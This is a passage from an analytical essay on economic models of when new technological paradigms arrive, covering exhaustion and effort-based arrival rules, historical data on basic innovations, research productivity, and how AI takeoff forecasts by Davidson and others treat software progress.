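The gap between the two rules widens with a larger increase in effort. If effort rises a hundredfold, the median wait is about twelve weeks under the first rule and almost three years under the second. The wait shrinks in proportion to the increase in effort under the first rule, but only roughly in proportion to its square root under the second, because the stock needs time to build up.

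The rules also differ if the money runs out and effort returns to its old level after five years without a discovery. Under the first rule, the arrival rate goes straight back to 0.03. Under the second, it stays at 0.105, three and a half times its old level, because people still know what they learned.

In the models by Van Zon and colleagues and by Comin and Mulani, the arrival rate of new paradigms depends on current research effort. A surge in effort would raise that rate immediately, provided that it reached basic research in the first model and the search for general innovations in the second. In Carlaw and Lipsey's model, a surge would not change the chance of a new paradigm arriving, but it would make later paradigms more valuable.

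In the model by Schaefer and colleagues, new paradigms depend on accumulated knowledge, but extra research at first sets progress back, and it helps later than it would under the simple rule in the table. The growth of B depends on Q/Z, the stock of quality improvements divided by the previous year's research spending. If spending suddenly doubled, Q/Z would halve. With their parameter values, Q can grow by at most about 3.4% a year, so the ratio would need at least 21 years to recover. Any paradigm that arrived just after the increase would start at about half the level it would otherwise have had, and the one after that would take longer to come. Schaefer and colleagues divide by spending partly for a technical reason, to stop the starting level of new paradigms from growing without limit. The delay is a side effect of that choice, so it is weak evidence that a burst of research would slow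 discovery.

Finding a paradigm probably takes both people and prior knowledge. Nobody could have built an electronic computer before electricity, however many engineers worked on it, and the knowledge that made one possible would not have produced one without engineers. One way to combine the rules is to multiply them, each raised to the power 0.5. A tenfold rise in effort then immediately multiplies the arrival rate by 3.2, and the growing stock of knowledge brings it to ten times its old level after 18 years. The median wait in the earlier example would be about five years.

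## How can exhaustion of one paradigm bring on the next?

In most of the models so far, the state of the current paradigm has little effect on the search for its successor. The model by van Zon and colleagues is a partial exception, because its researchers gradually return to basic research as the remaining peripherals become less profitable. Other economists have built models around this shift. In these models, refinements lose value as a paradigm is exhausted, until looking for a new one becomes more profitable than improving the old one.

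### Refine or explore

The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Rafael Rob distinguished in 1990 between intensive search, which looks for improvements along a known line, and extensive search, which opens an unknown one. In their model, a searcher chooses one of the two each period. *Research Cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2007) reports that this model produces cycles of innovation only for a middle range of parameter values. One would expect this, because the searcher has little reason to refine a known line when new ones are cheap and promising, and little reason to leave it when new ones are expensive or poor.

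Bramoullé and Saint-Paul apply the same choice to a community of scientists, who divide their time between existing fields and new ones. Scientists in the model want a reputation, and in the simplest version a paper in an existing field adds this much to it:

value of the next paper = w − c × ln(n/n0)

Here w is the quality of the field, n is the stock of papers it already has, n0 is the stock a new field starts with, and c determines how fast papers lose value. Each doubling of n lowers the value of the next paper by about 0.69c. The alternative is to start a new field, whose quality nobody knows until the first paper exists. This takes more work, so the time needed for one ordinary paper yields only g papers in new fields, with g below 1. The value of exploring is therefore g times the average quality of a field, and the switching condition is:

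explore when g × average w > w − c × ln(n/n0)

The right-hand side refers to the best refinement still available. In a numerical illustration, Bramoullé and Saint-Paul draw w uniformly between 0 and 1 and set c at 0.3, g at 0.7 and n0 at 2. Exploring is worth 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. In the best possible field, the next paper is worth 1 at the start, 0.79 when the stock reaches 4, 0.58 at 8 and 0.38 at 16. Its value falls to 0.35 when the stock reaches about 17.5, and scientists then leave the field. They leave a field of average quality when the stock reaches 3.3, and they never work on the 35% of fields that start below 0.35.

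The next table applies this rule to a community with one unit of research time per period and one unit of untouched fields. It uses Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's assumption that nobody goes back to older fields after a wave of new ones.

| Period | Time spent refining | Time spent on new fields | Value of the last refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0.37 |
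| 4 | 34% | 66% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 55% | 45% | 0.35 |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 0.36 |
| 8 | 6% | 94% | 0.35 |

New fields come in irregular waves, even though nothing outside the community changes. With these numbers, each unit of time spent exploring opens up enough fields to absorb 2.3 units of refinement in the next period, which temporarily leaves less time for exploration. The waves continue forever if this figure is above 1 and die down if it is below 1.

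Faster exhaustion makes the waves less likely. If c is 0.5 instead of 0.3, a unit of exploration attracts only 0.96 units of refinement, and the community slowly settles into spending about half its time on new fields in every period. So new paradigms could arrive steadily in an economy that exhausts them quickly, but in bursts after long quiet spells in one that exhausts them slowly.

Uncertainty about quality has the opposite effect. Somebody who starts a new field can expect only average quality, while somebody who refines can pick the best existing field. If every field had a quality of exactly 0.5, exploring would still be worth 0.35, but a unit of exploration would attract only 0.9 units of refinement instead of 2.3.

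### Who gets the benefit of a new field

In the simplest version, the scientist who opens a field gets credit for the first paper but not for those that follow, so exploring looks less valuable than it is. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul add a citation premium, which rewards a paper for its field's growth in the next period. In the example above, a premium of 0.75 raises the value of exploring from 0.35 to 0.54. Scientists then leave the best fields when the stock reaches about 9 papers instead of 17.5, and the waves die down.

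For commercial research, Bramoullé and Saint-Paul reinterpret the premium as royalties that later inventors pay to earlier ones. They show that without any premium, researchers in a steady state value new fields less than a planner who cared about future generations would. Under the switching condition, researchers therefore stay in old fields too long, so exhaustion can bring on a search later than would be best for everyone. Comin and Mulani's model has the same payment problem in a different setting.

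In the published version of their article, Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010) write that their analysis gives a rigorous foundation to the theory of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who described revolutions interrupting long periods of "normal science". Their model produces a similar alternation for a different reason. Kuhn's scientists lose confidence in a paradigm because they keep meeting results it cannot explain, while scientists in the model leave because the remaining papers are not worth writing.

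### Opportunity as a resource

Ola Olsson treats the room for improvement within a paradigm as a stock, which he calls technological opportunity. Small improvements use it up and radical innovations renew it. In *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* (2001), he argues that radical innovation is costly and risky, so it is profitable only when small improvements have nearly exhausted the stock and driven profits and growth towards zero. In *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005), he finds that a larger pool of researchers makes paradigm shifts more frequent in the long run but has an ambiguous effect on growth in the short run. The shifts probably become more frequent because more researchers use up the stock sooner.

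The photo camera is an example of how the stock of technological opportunity fills and empties. *Technological Opportunity, Long-Run Growth, and Convergence* (Growiec and Schumacher, 2007) dates its invention by Joseph Niépce to 1814, when one picture took eight hours and the device was of no use to the economy. Exposure times of two or three seconds came in 1851, roll film in 1888 and colour film in 1941. In this view, the invention adds to the stock of opportunity but not to productivity, and the later improvements draw on that stock to make the camera useful.

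Two equations describe the process:

yearly growth of knowledge = refinements

yearly change in opportunity = radical innovations − refinements

In Olsson's model, researchers all work on refinements or all work on radical innovation, and they switch together. This follows from his assumption that doubling the researchers in either activity doubles its output. Growiec and Schumacher find this unconvincing because people do both at once. They instead assume diminishing returns to research effort, with an effort exponent p below 1.

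In a simplified version with p equal to 0.5, researchers divide themselves so that an extra person adds the same value in either activity. If refinements are worth twice as much as radical innovations for a given number of people, 20% of researchers explore. As refinements lose value, the share rises to 50% when the two are worth the same and 80% when refinements are worth half as much. This fourfold rise in explorers only doubles the flow of radical innovations.

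These assumptions determine how the factor x in the general arrival-rate formula rises with the used-up share z. Under Olsson's all-or-nothing switching, x is zero until the paradigm is nearly exhausted and then jumps. With diminishing returns, x climbs gradually, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

A paradigm can run out of natural resources as well as ideas. *Technological Opportunities and Growth in the Natural Resource Sector* extends Olsson's approach to industries where the prevailing paradigm determines which resources people can use. A shortage of either technological opportunities or resources can then prompt a radical innovation, which makes more of both available.

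### Three ways exhaustion can induce a new paradigm

People who say that exhaustion "induces" the next paradigm may mean that researchers change what they work on, that research as a whole grows, or that firms adopt an existing idea.

**The same effort changes direction.** In the models of Olsson and of Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, exhaustion redirects research but doesn't increase the total, which limits how much it can raise the arrival rate. If a tenth of researchers are already exploring, the rate can rise at most tenfold when the rest join them, and at most 3.2-fold if it grows with the square root of the number exploring (p = 0.5).

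**Total effort rises.** *Endogenous Growth Cycles* (Wälde 2005) models people who divide their savings between buying more machines and paying for research into better ones. As machines accumulate, each additional one earns less, while the reward for successful research grows. People therefore spend more and more on research until it succeeds, and a boom follows.

However, more spending does not make success more likely on the path that Wälde analyses. The arrival rate depends on research spending divided by difficulty, and he assumes, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, that difficulty grows with the capital stock. Spending and difficulty therefore rise together, and the rate stays constant. He also considers a version in which only past inventions make research harder, where a 50% rise in spending between two inventions would raise the rate by about 22% (with an effort exponent of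 0.5). Wälde's inventions are also much smaller than paradigms, since he wants to explain fluctuations as short as four or five years.

**People adopt an idea that already exists.** *Endogenous Growth and Cycles with a Continuum of Technologies* (Horii, 2001) assumes that better technologies are already available, but firms do not use them because developing a product with an unfamiliar technology costs too much. Each product developed with the current technology adds to public knowledge about it, and adds a little to knowledge about related technologies.

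Suppose developing a product takes 1 + 20/K units of labour, where K is the experience people have with the technology used. A better technology would earn twice the profit per product, and each product developed with the old one adds one unit of experience with the old technology and an eighth of a unit with the better one. After 40 products, a new product takes 1.5 units of labour with the old technology and 5 with the better one, so firms keep using the old one. After 120 products, the figures are 1.17 and 2.33. The better technology now takes exactly twice the labour for twice the profit, and from then on firms switch. By this point, more experience with the old technology hardly reduces the labour it requires, while more experience with the better one still reduces it substantially.

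Here nobody discovers anything at the moment of the switch, whereas in the other two cases, when researchers change direction or research grows, somebody still has to find the new paradigm. The next table starts from the end of the example for the model by van Zon and colleagues, with 10 of 100 researchers exploring and an average wait of 100 years.

| Response to exhaustion | Explorers | Arrival rate per year | Average wait |
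|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| All researchers explore | 100 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Research doubles, with the same split | 20 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| Firms take up an idea on the shelf | Any number | Irrelevant to this switch | As long as adoption takes |

When a paradigm is exhausted and people adopt an idea that was discovered decades earlier but not yet used, exhaustion can look like the cause of the discovery. Such a transition is also a poor guide to later ones, because once people have used up the existing ideas, the wait for a new paradigm depends on the arrival rate again. The claim that AI laboratories already have successors to their current methods implies that they have such unused ideas.

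Horii also shows that a large stock of ideas need not produce distinct paradigms. If firms expect one another to move to a slightly better technology every day, they do so, and progress is smooth. If they expect one another to stay with the same technology, it becomes cheap enough to be worth keeping, and progress comes in jumps. Progress tends to be slower on average when it comes in jumps, but consumers may still be better off because cheap development gives them a larger variety of products.

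### A reason to search does not guarantee a find

The main objection to exhaustion-dependent arrival is that running out of improvements motivates people to look for a new paradigm but does not guarantee that there is one to find, so a field may stall. The models avoid this outcome mostly by assumption.

Bramoullé and Saint-Paul assume that time spent exploring always produces new fields. Only the quality of each field is random, and because there are very many of them, the average is certain. Scientists eventually stop refining old fields because the value of refining falls without limit, while the value of exploring does not. The model also assumes that new fields are as good on average as the old ones were. If the next generation were half as good, exploring would be worth 0.175 in the earlier example, and scientists would keep working on the best current field until it had 31 papers instead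 of 17.5, then switch to something worse. In terms of the general formula, this model has no difficulty factor.

Horii's firms cannot run out of better technologies either, because he assumes an unlimited range of them. In Wälde's model, growth slows towards a standstill while research fails, and the economy stays there until research succeeds. Research is certain to succeed eventually because the arrival rate never falls to zero, but there is no upper limit on the wait.

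Olsson comes closest to admitting this objection, because radical innovations in his model draw on discoveries that come from outside the model or that people make unintentionally. Penicillin, another of Growiec and Schumacher's examples, fits this description. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria on a plate he had left out, but penicillin was too weak and unstable to be a useful drug until Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley improved it. Exhaustion can explain why people put such a discovery to use, but it did not cause Fleming's accident.

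Growth can end permanently in only one of these models. In the later version of their article, Growiec and Schumacher (2012) make refinements depend on opportunity and radical innovations depend on accumulated knowledge, with opportunity and knowledge each raised to a power. They conclude that if the exponent on opportunity is larger, refinement depletes opportunity faster than radical work renews it, and growth ends.

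Their equations do not seem to support this as long as a fixed share of researchers keeps doing radical work. As opportunity approaches zero, refinements dwindle, but radical innovations continue because knowledge never shrinks, so opportunity must start to recover before it runs out. If the power on knowledge is 0.2, the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and p is 0.5, knowledge still grows by about 0.6% a year in the long run. Growth would end only if researchers gave up radical work or that work stopped producing anything, and the equations rule out the second.

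People in a stalled field can't tell whether they are unlucky or whether there is nothing to find. Suppose they start 80% confident that a successor paradigm exists, and that if it does, their search would find it at a rate of 0.1 a year. After twenty years without success, they should put the probability that no successor exists at 65%, up from 20%. The expected value of exploring has then more than halved, and some researchers may reasonably go back to small refinements or leave the field. The switching condition can therefore reverse, so that exhaustion reduces the search for a new paradigm.

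More research effort makes a field spend a larger share of its time stalled, unless it speeds up discovery of new paradigms as much as refinement of existing ones. Suppose refining a paradigm until it is exhausted takes 20 years and finding the next takes another 10, so the field is stalled for a third of the time. If a tenfold rise in effort makes both stages ten times faster, the cycle takes 3 years and the field is still stalled for a third of it. If discoveries come from outside at a fixed rate, refinement takes 2 years but the wait is still 10, so the field is stalled for 83% of the time. If the rate of discovery grows with the square root of effort, the wait is 3.2 years and the field is stalled for 61% of the time.

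## Can historical data tell the arrival rules apart?

Each arrival rule implies a different pattern in the dates of past inventions. Under a constant rate, the dates should be irregular and unrelated to the state of the economy. Under an exhaustion rule, new technologies should appear when the returns from old ones have run out. Under an effort rule, they should come faster as the number of researchers grows, unless they also get harder to find. Paradigms are too rare for much statistical work, since the list by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar has only eleven general purpose technologies in two centuries. Economists have mostly used longer lists of "basic innovations", which are radical new products and processes that can open up whole industries.

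### Do basic innovations come in clusters?

Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1930s that innovation causes long economic swings. Many economists also credit him with the idea that basic innovations come in bunches about fifty years apart, but Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, finds no such claim in his work. Schumpeter wrote that a radical innovation attracts a swarm of imitators, which does not imply that unrelated radical innovations arrive together. Later economists nevertheless tested whether they do.

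In 1975 Gerhard Mensch concluded that basic innovations cluster towards the end of economic downswings, while the inventions behind them are spread more randomly. He took his dates from a 1958 study of inventions by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman and applied a runs test, in which few switches between high and low values indicate clustering. He explained the pattern with a "depression trigger", meaning that firms neglect untried inventions while existing technologies are profitable and develop them when falling profits leave no alternative. This resembles the exhaustion models in which firms take up an idea already on the shelf. So even if Mensch was right, chance could still govern when people discover new technologies, because his result concerns when they adopt them.

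According to Silverberg, Clark, Freeman and Soete objected in 1981 that the 1958 study was not a representative sample, that it dealt more with inventions than with innovations, and that Mensch had used it somewhat arbitrarily. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) reports that the three also found much weaker clustering than Mensch had, mostly at the beginning of the upswing.

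Alfred Kleinknecht used more data and supported Mensch. He merged several lists and counted an innovation once for every list that included it, so widely recognised innovations carried more weight. He then compared different stretches of the long wave, using tests designed for normally distributed data. Silverberg considers this method fatally flawed, because counts of randomly arriving events follow a Poisson distribution. Any random series also has stretches above and below its average, and an analyst who chooses where the stretches begin and end may just be selecting these. Repeated counting is also a problem, because if every innovation appears three times in the total, the variance of the yearly figures is three times their mean even when innovations arrive at random.

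A variance above the mean, called overdispersion, is the usual sign of clustering. Random arrival alone produces some bunches. With an average of two innovations a year, 14% of years have none and 5% have five or more. The data must be more uneven than this to be evidence of clustering.

In 1993 Silverberg and Lehnert tested several lists of innovations against a Poisson process. They found that the arrival rate had risen by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list. A rising rate can look like clustering, because the later years contain more innovations. After they removed the trend, some overdispersion remained, but much less.

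In *Breaking the waves* (2003), Silverberg and Verspagen then used Poisson regression to estimate how the arrival rate changed over time. They merged two older lists of innovations, one by Haustein and Neuwirth and one by van Duijn. De Groot and Franses describe the merged list as a yearly series from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year. Each innovation counts once, under the earlier date if the two lists disagree.

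The best model had a curved trend and an arrival rate that also varied at random from year to year. It fitted significantly better than a pure Poisson model, so the list contains real clusters. But Silverberg reports that tests found no evidence of a regular period or of busy years leading to more busy years. In *Breaking the Waves*, an earlier version of the article, Silverberg and Verspagen defined clustering in several ways and found evidence only for the weakest definition, overdispersion. They concluded that economists who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

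De Groot and Franses did find cycles in the same list. They tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years, kept the five that fitted best (5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years) and combined them with a rising trend. By their calculations, the 13-year and 34-year cycles are not statistically significant. The other three are, but picking the best of 66 candidates will produce some good fits by chance. Their model also leaves out the random variation in the rate that Silverberg and Verspagen found, which makes any pattern look more certain than it is.

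The innovation cycles don't match the economy's long waves consistently either. Innovations were rarest at the low point of the wave between 1750 and 1850, but most common at the low point from 1883. Mensch's theory that depressions trigger innovation predicts a peak in innovations at the low point in both periods.

Many studies have found fifty-year waves, and *When is a Wave a Wave?* (Silverberg, 2005) offers an explanation. In many economic series, slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones at every scale. The strongest apparent cycle in such a series is half as long as the period it covers. Twentieth-century economists had 100 to 150 years of statistics, so they found cycles of 50 to 60 years, while political scientists with 500 years of data found longer ones.

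The most useful result for comparing the arrival rules is the upward trend in de Groot and Franses's estimates, which imply that the rate rose from about 0.3 basic innovations a year in 1764 to about 2.8 in 1976. That contradicts a constant rate and fits an effort rule. If research effort grew by 4% a year and the arrival rate by 1%, the effort exponent p would be 0.25, or higher if innovations became harder to find. However, the trend may partly reflect that people who compile such lists probably know recent inventions better than old ones.

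The clusters are less informative. Under an exhaustion rule, successive paradigms in one industry should come at more even intervals than chance would produce, because the rate is low just after an arrival and rises later. But the lists cover many industries, and many independent sequences combined look like a Poisson process whatever rule each one follows. The remaining overdispersion has several possible causes, such as wars that redirect research or inventions that make others possible. Silverberg and Verspagen also built a model of technology as a space with many dimensions, in which innovations cluster without any long wave and the most radical ones cluster the most.

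### Choosing and dating the innovations

All these tests depend on judgments about which innovations are basic and when they happened. Silverberg sees no objective way to choose them, and compilers have mostly relied on expert opinion. The counts also give a minor innovation the same weight as the steam engine. Analysts can weight innovations by importance, but Kleinknecht's method shows how easily the weights can create a pattern.

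Dates are just as uncertain. Someone could date penicillin to Fleming's accident or to the later work that made it a usable drug, and the camera to Niépce's invention or to roll film 74 years later. Silverberg and Verspagen chose the earliest date, which is at least consistent. But Clark, Freeman and Soete argued that the date when an innovation spreads matters more, and that can be much later. Silverberg and Lehnert found that innovation had almost no correlation with productivity growth in the same years but predicted it well 20 to 30 years later. In their model, causation ran only from innovation to the economy, which counts against the idea that slumps cause innovations.

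Recent paradigms have the same problem. As Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, deep learning spent decades as a minority approach that most of the field had discarded. It became dominant only after 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program, showed what it could do, but it was found decades earlier. In a list where paradigms are 18 years apart on average, an error of decades can change the order of events as well as the gaps between them.

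### More researchers, less progress from each

Lists of innovations don't include research effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured it directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology, or of a whole economy's productivity, by the effective number of researchers working on it. This ratio, which they called research productivity, has fallen steeply. Lu and colleagues summarise the economy-wide decline as a halving roughly every thirteen years. At that pace, an economy needs twice as many researchers every thirteen years to keep growing at the same rate, and 32 times as many after 65 years.

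Erdil and colleagues describe several problems with such measurements. Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by wages, which overstates the growth in effort if each added researcher is less productive than the average one. Productivity is also hard to measure, because economists calculate it as the growth that remains after accounting for machines, labour and education. If they also attribute some growth to a better allocation of workers, less remains to attribute to ideas.

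Bloom and his co-authors also had to leave out many technologies because they could not match research effort to results. They had a good record of falling prices for artificial light, for example, but the price fell because of electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all the research behind them. Light would have been one of the most relevant cases for the arrival of paradigms, because entirely different approaches replaced one another. The method works best where one group of people improves one thing for a long time.

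Lu and colleagues mention that large language models have recently boosted research productivity. But the two articles they cite, from 2025 and 2026, are about scientific publications. Scientists may now write more papers for the same amount of work without the economy growing any faster.

The fall in research productivity doesn't by itself show that ideas are getting harder to find, or that p and the difficulty factor d are both significant. Research productivity is measured as growth divided by the number of researchers, so it falls whenever growth is steady and the number of researchers rises, even if research has no effect on growth. If productivity grew at 2% a year for unrelated reasons while the number of researchers doubled every thirteen years, the ratio would halve every thirteen years, exactly as it does in the real figures. Most economists have good reasons to reject the idea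 that research has no effect, but those reasons don't come from this measurement. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of other estimates, which found weakly diminishing returns to accumulated ideas and fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, though these results need not hold for paradigms.

### Does a breakthrough use up its successor?

In the standard models, all that matters about researchers is how many there are, but Lu and colleagues argue that how varied the research is also matters. If new paradigms combine existing ideas, and everyone works on the winning approach, the field may use up the variety that its next paradigm needs. They tested this on 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025.

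They first measured how concentrated researchers' attention is. They extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient was roughly flat until 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. The share of computer science papers about AI rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period. AlexNet had no such effect in 2012.

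Researchers also changed fields. Lu and colleagues recorded 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54% of them ended in AI, which means more people entered AI than left it. However, their definition of AI includes topics such as fuzzy logic and QR codes, so a move into AI may not be a move into deep learning.

To measure exhaustion, they treated every noun in an abstract as an idea. A noun is "stable" in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. An idea is new in the first year it is stable and dead after three years without being stable. The share of new ideas rose and then fell after both AlexNet and the Transformer. The number of active ideas followed an S-curve in each period and then dropped below it. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. For language models, the drop began before the number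 of active ideas had reached its new ceiling.

Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were almost certainly in use in computer science before 2017, so the most important idea of that year may not have registered as new, whereas a product name would. A word can also disappear from abstracts because everybody takes the idea for granted. And the threshold stays at ten papers while the field grows. More rare words therefore reach it, so the number of active ideas would rise even if the field had become no more varied. Lu and colleagues got the same pattern with different software and with phrases instead of single nouns, which removes some of these doubts but not the one about the threshold.

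The evidence for exhaustion consists of about 35 yearly totals, although these count an enormous number of papers. Lu and colleagues divide the totals into three periods, before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017, and fit a curve with six adjustable parameters to each. The middle period has at most six totals, and a six-parameter curve can fit almost any series that short. The fit for those years is therefore weak evidence that the number of ideas followed an S-curve and then declined.

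The data after 2022 are thinner still. A noun needs ten papers in the following year to count, so 2024 is the last year that Lu and colleagues could classify with papers up to 2025. That leaves about two yearly totals for the period of large language models. If their December 2025 database was missing some of that year's papers, words would drop out of the 2024 total for that reason alone. Scientists have also started using language models to write abstracts, which may change the vocabulary without changing the ideas. Lu and colleagues say this period is too short for a definitive claim, although their article's title is less cautious.

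They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology, where researchers determine the shapes of proteins. New ideas peaked as cryo-electron microscopy matured, and were already declining before *Nature Methods* named the technique method of the year in 2015. A second, weaker peak followed AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold revived many nearly dormant ideas by solving structures that had blocked research. This supports the claim that breakthroughs produce a burst of new ideas that fades, but it is awkward for the broader argument because AlphaFold restored some of the field's variety.

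It is also unclear what counts as a paradigm. AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models all use deep learning, so they may be better seen as big steps within one paradigm. Nobody has yet observed how a long focus on deep learning affects the search for its successor.

In the model by van Zon and colleagues, extra researchers do not bring the next paradigm closer if they all join the dominant approach. Lu and colleagues think this concentration also shrinks the stock of ideas from which researchers could assemble a successor. In that case, a surge of effort could lower the arrival rate, which would make p negative for the field as a whole.

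Whether this happens depends on absolute numbers as well as shares. The share of computer science outside AI fell from 60% to about 45%, so the other subfields published fewer papers only if the whole field grew by less than a third. Lu and colleagues describe the field as expanding, so the other subfields may well have grown too. Concentration may even be an efficient way to develop a promising paradigm, though Lu and colleagues reply that a field can concentrate and still keep some variety if its institutions protect it.

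### One past, several rules

Even perfect dates and perfect measures of effort might not show which arrival rule is right, because rising difficulty can cancel steady growth in effort. If effort grows tenfold every decade, p is 0.3 and each paradigm is twice as hard to find as the one before, one paradigm arrives per decade on average, the same as with a constant rate of 0.1 a year.

The same is true for any p if d = 10^p, for example p = 1 and d = 10. An exhaustion rule can also fit if each paradigm offers enough additional room for improvement to keep the larger workforce busy for a decade.

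The rules differ slightly in how regular the gaps are. Under an effort rule, the gap after an early arrival tends to be longer, because the next paradigm is harder to find and effort has had little time to grow. The gap after a late arrival tends to be shorter because effort has built up. The table compares the three cases.

| | Constant rate | p = 0.3, d = 2 | p = 1, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between paradigms | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
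| Gaps shorter than 5 years | 39% | 32% | 20% |
| Gaps longer than 20 years | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Arrival rate after a sudden 900-fold rise in effort | Unchanged | Rises 7.7-fold | Rises 900-fold |

Of the ten gaps between eleven general purpose technologies, about four should be shorter than half the average gap under a constant rate, three with p at 0.3 and two with p at 1. Luck alone could easily produce a difference that small, and changing a few disputed dates could reverse it. The trend over time is also weak evidence. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list has four technologies in the nineteenth century and seven in the twentieth, but a constant rate would produce a split at least that uneven 55% of the time.

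We can therefore use past data to estimate how often paradigms arrived, and perhaps the ratio of p to the logarithm of d, but not p itself. The last row of the table depends entirely on p, because a 900-fold jump in effort is too sudden for rising difficulty to offset.

A sudden jump in past effort would be a better test than any number of years of steady growth. Wars and crash programmes come closest, but their increases in effort are modest, and they also change what researchers look for. Suppose effort rises fivefold for five years, and the arrival rate was 0.1 per year before the rise. The chance of a new paradigm in those five years is 39% under a constant rate and 56% with p at 0.3, so one such episode would be weak evidence for either. With p at 1 the chance is 92%, so a few large surges that produced no paradigm would be good evidence against the rules in which arrival depends most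 strongly on effort.

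## How do AI takeoff models treat new paradigms?

We can't tell from history how strongly research effort speeds up the arrival of new paradigms, so anyone who models AI takeoff has to assume an answer, and most modellers don't state theirs. Their equations represent progress as a quantity, usually called software, that improves smoothly as research accumulates, with no separate paradigms and no arrival rate. The assumption is implicit in how they define software, what returns to research they choose and how far they let software improve.

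### Scaling up the current approach

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was an early formal model of this kind. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson measured takeoff from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, so his takeoff starts earlier than in later models, which begin once AI has automated AI research. His best guess was that training the second system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Effective compute counts better software as well as more computing power, so if software doubles, developers can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. If human investment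 alone raised effective compute about 3.2-fold a year, the 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. In his best-guess simulation, AI systems shorten this to about five years by helping with research and raising economic output. The median over many simulations with randomly drawn parameters was about three years.

Davidson wrote that in this framework fully capable AI comes from improving and scaling current approaches, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". He assumed that researchers could have built such AI with 2020 algorithms if they had had enough computing power, and his median estimate of the requirement was 10^36 operations. A new paradigm can therefore only reduce the computing power needed for training. One that learned 1,000 times more efficiently would cut the requirement to 10^33 operations, which equals about ten years of ordinary progress, since Davidson estimated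 that software was doubling about once a year. His equations can't produce such a jump, because in them software improves continuously with research.

Davidson adjusted his results by eye to allow for sudden breakthroughs, and he also allowed for delays in training and deploying new systems. His median stayed at about three years, but the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th rose from 12.5 years to 20.

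### One curve for all software

Later models start from full automation of AI research and hold the stock of computers fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines software as everything in AI except the hardware, including ideas for new paradigms such as the general principle behind deep learning. Discovering the successor to deep learning would therefore count as software progress, on the same smooth curve as a small improvement to a training method.

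The data behind the curve also mix progress within a paradigm with progress from new ones. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That period includes the invention of the Transformer in 2017, so anyone who extends the trend assumes that advances as large as the Transformer will continue.

They also used the record of computer algorithms of all kinds to consider how fast software might improve after a switch to a very different type of AI. On very large problems, nearly half of algorithm classes barely improved over several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. A successor to deep learning could therefore improve much more slowly than language models have, even if it arrived soon.

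Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns this into a simulation. Its law of motion is the law of idea production with an extra input:

growth rate of S = constant × R^λ × S^(−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of software and R is research input, which combines labour L with computing power C for experiments. AI does all the labour, so L is proportional to S, while C is fixed. The exponent α measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. The returns parameter becomes r = λα/β, which is lower than λ/β because computing power doesn't grow with the number of researchers. With the median values λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 1.2, and at first each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before.

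The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold rise in research labour. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in recent years, with a median of 8.

If r stayed above 1, software would reach infinity in a finite time, so the model has a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting level. Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, and it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r falls below 1 after a sixth of that distance, so progress speeds up for a little under two orders of magnitude and then slows down. With all parameters at their medians, the pace peaks only about 30% above its starting level, but the first year still brings roughly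 four years of progress at the recent rate.

Davidson and Houlden ran their model with many randomly drawn sets of parameters. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. Three years of progress means a thousandfold rise in effective compute. When AI sped up research gradually before fully automating it, the shares were 59% and 32%. Davidson and Houlden think that thirty years of progress in one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or, more plausibly, a major paradigm shift.

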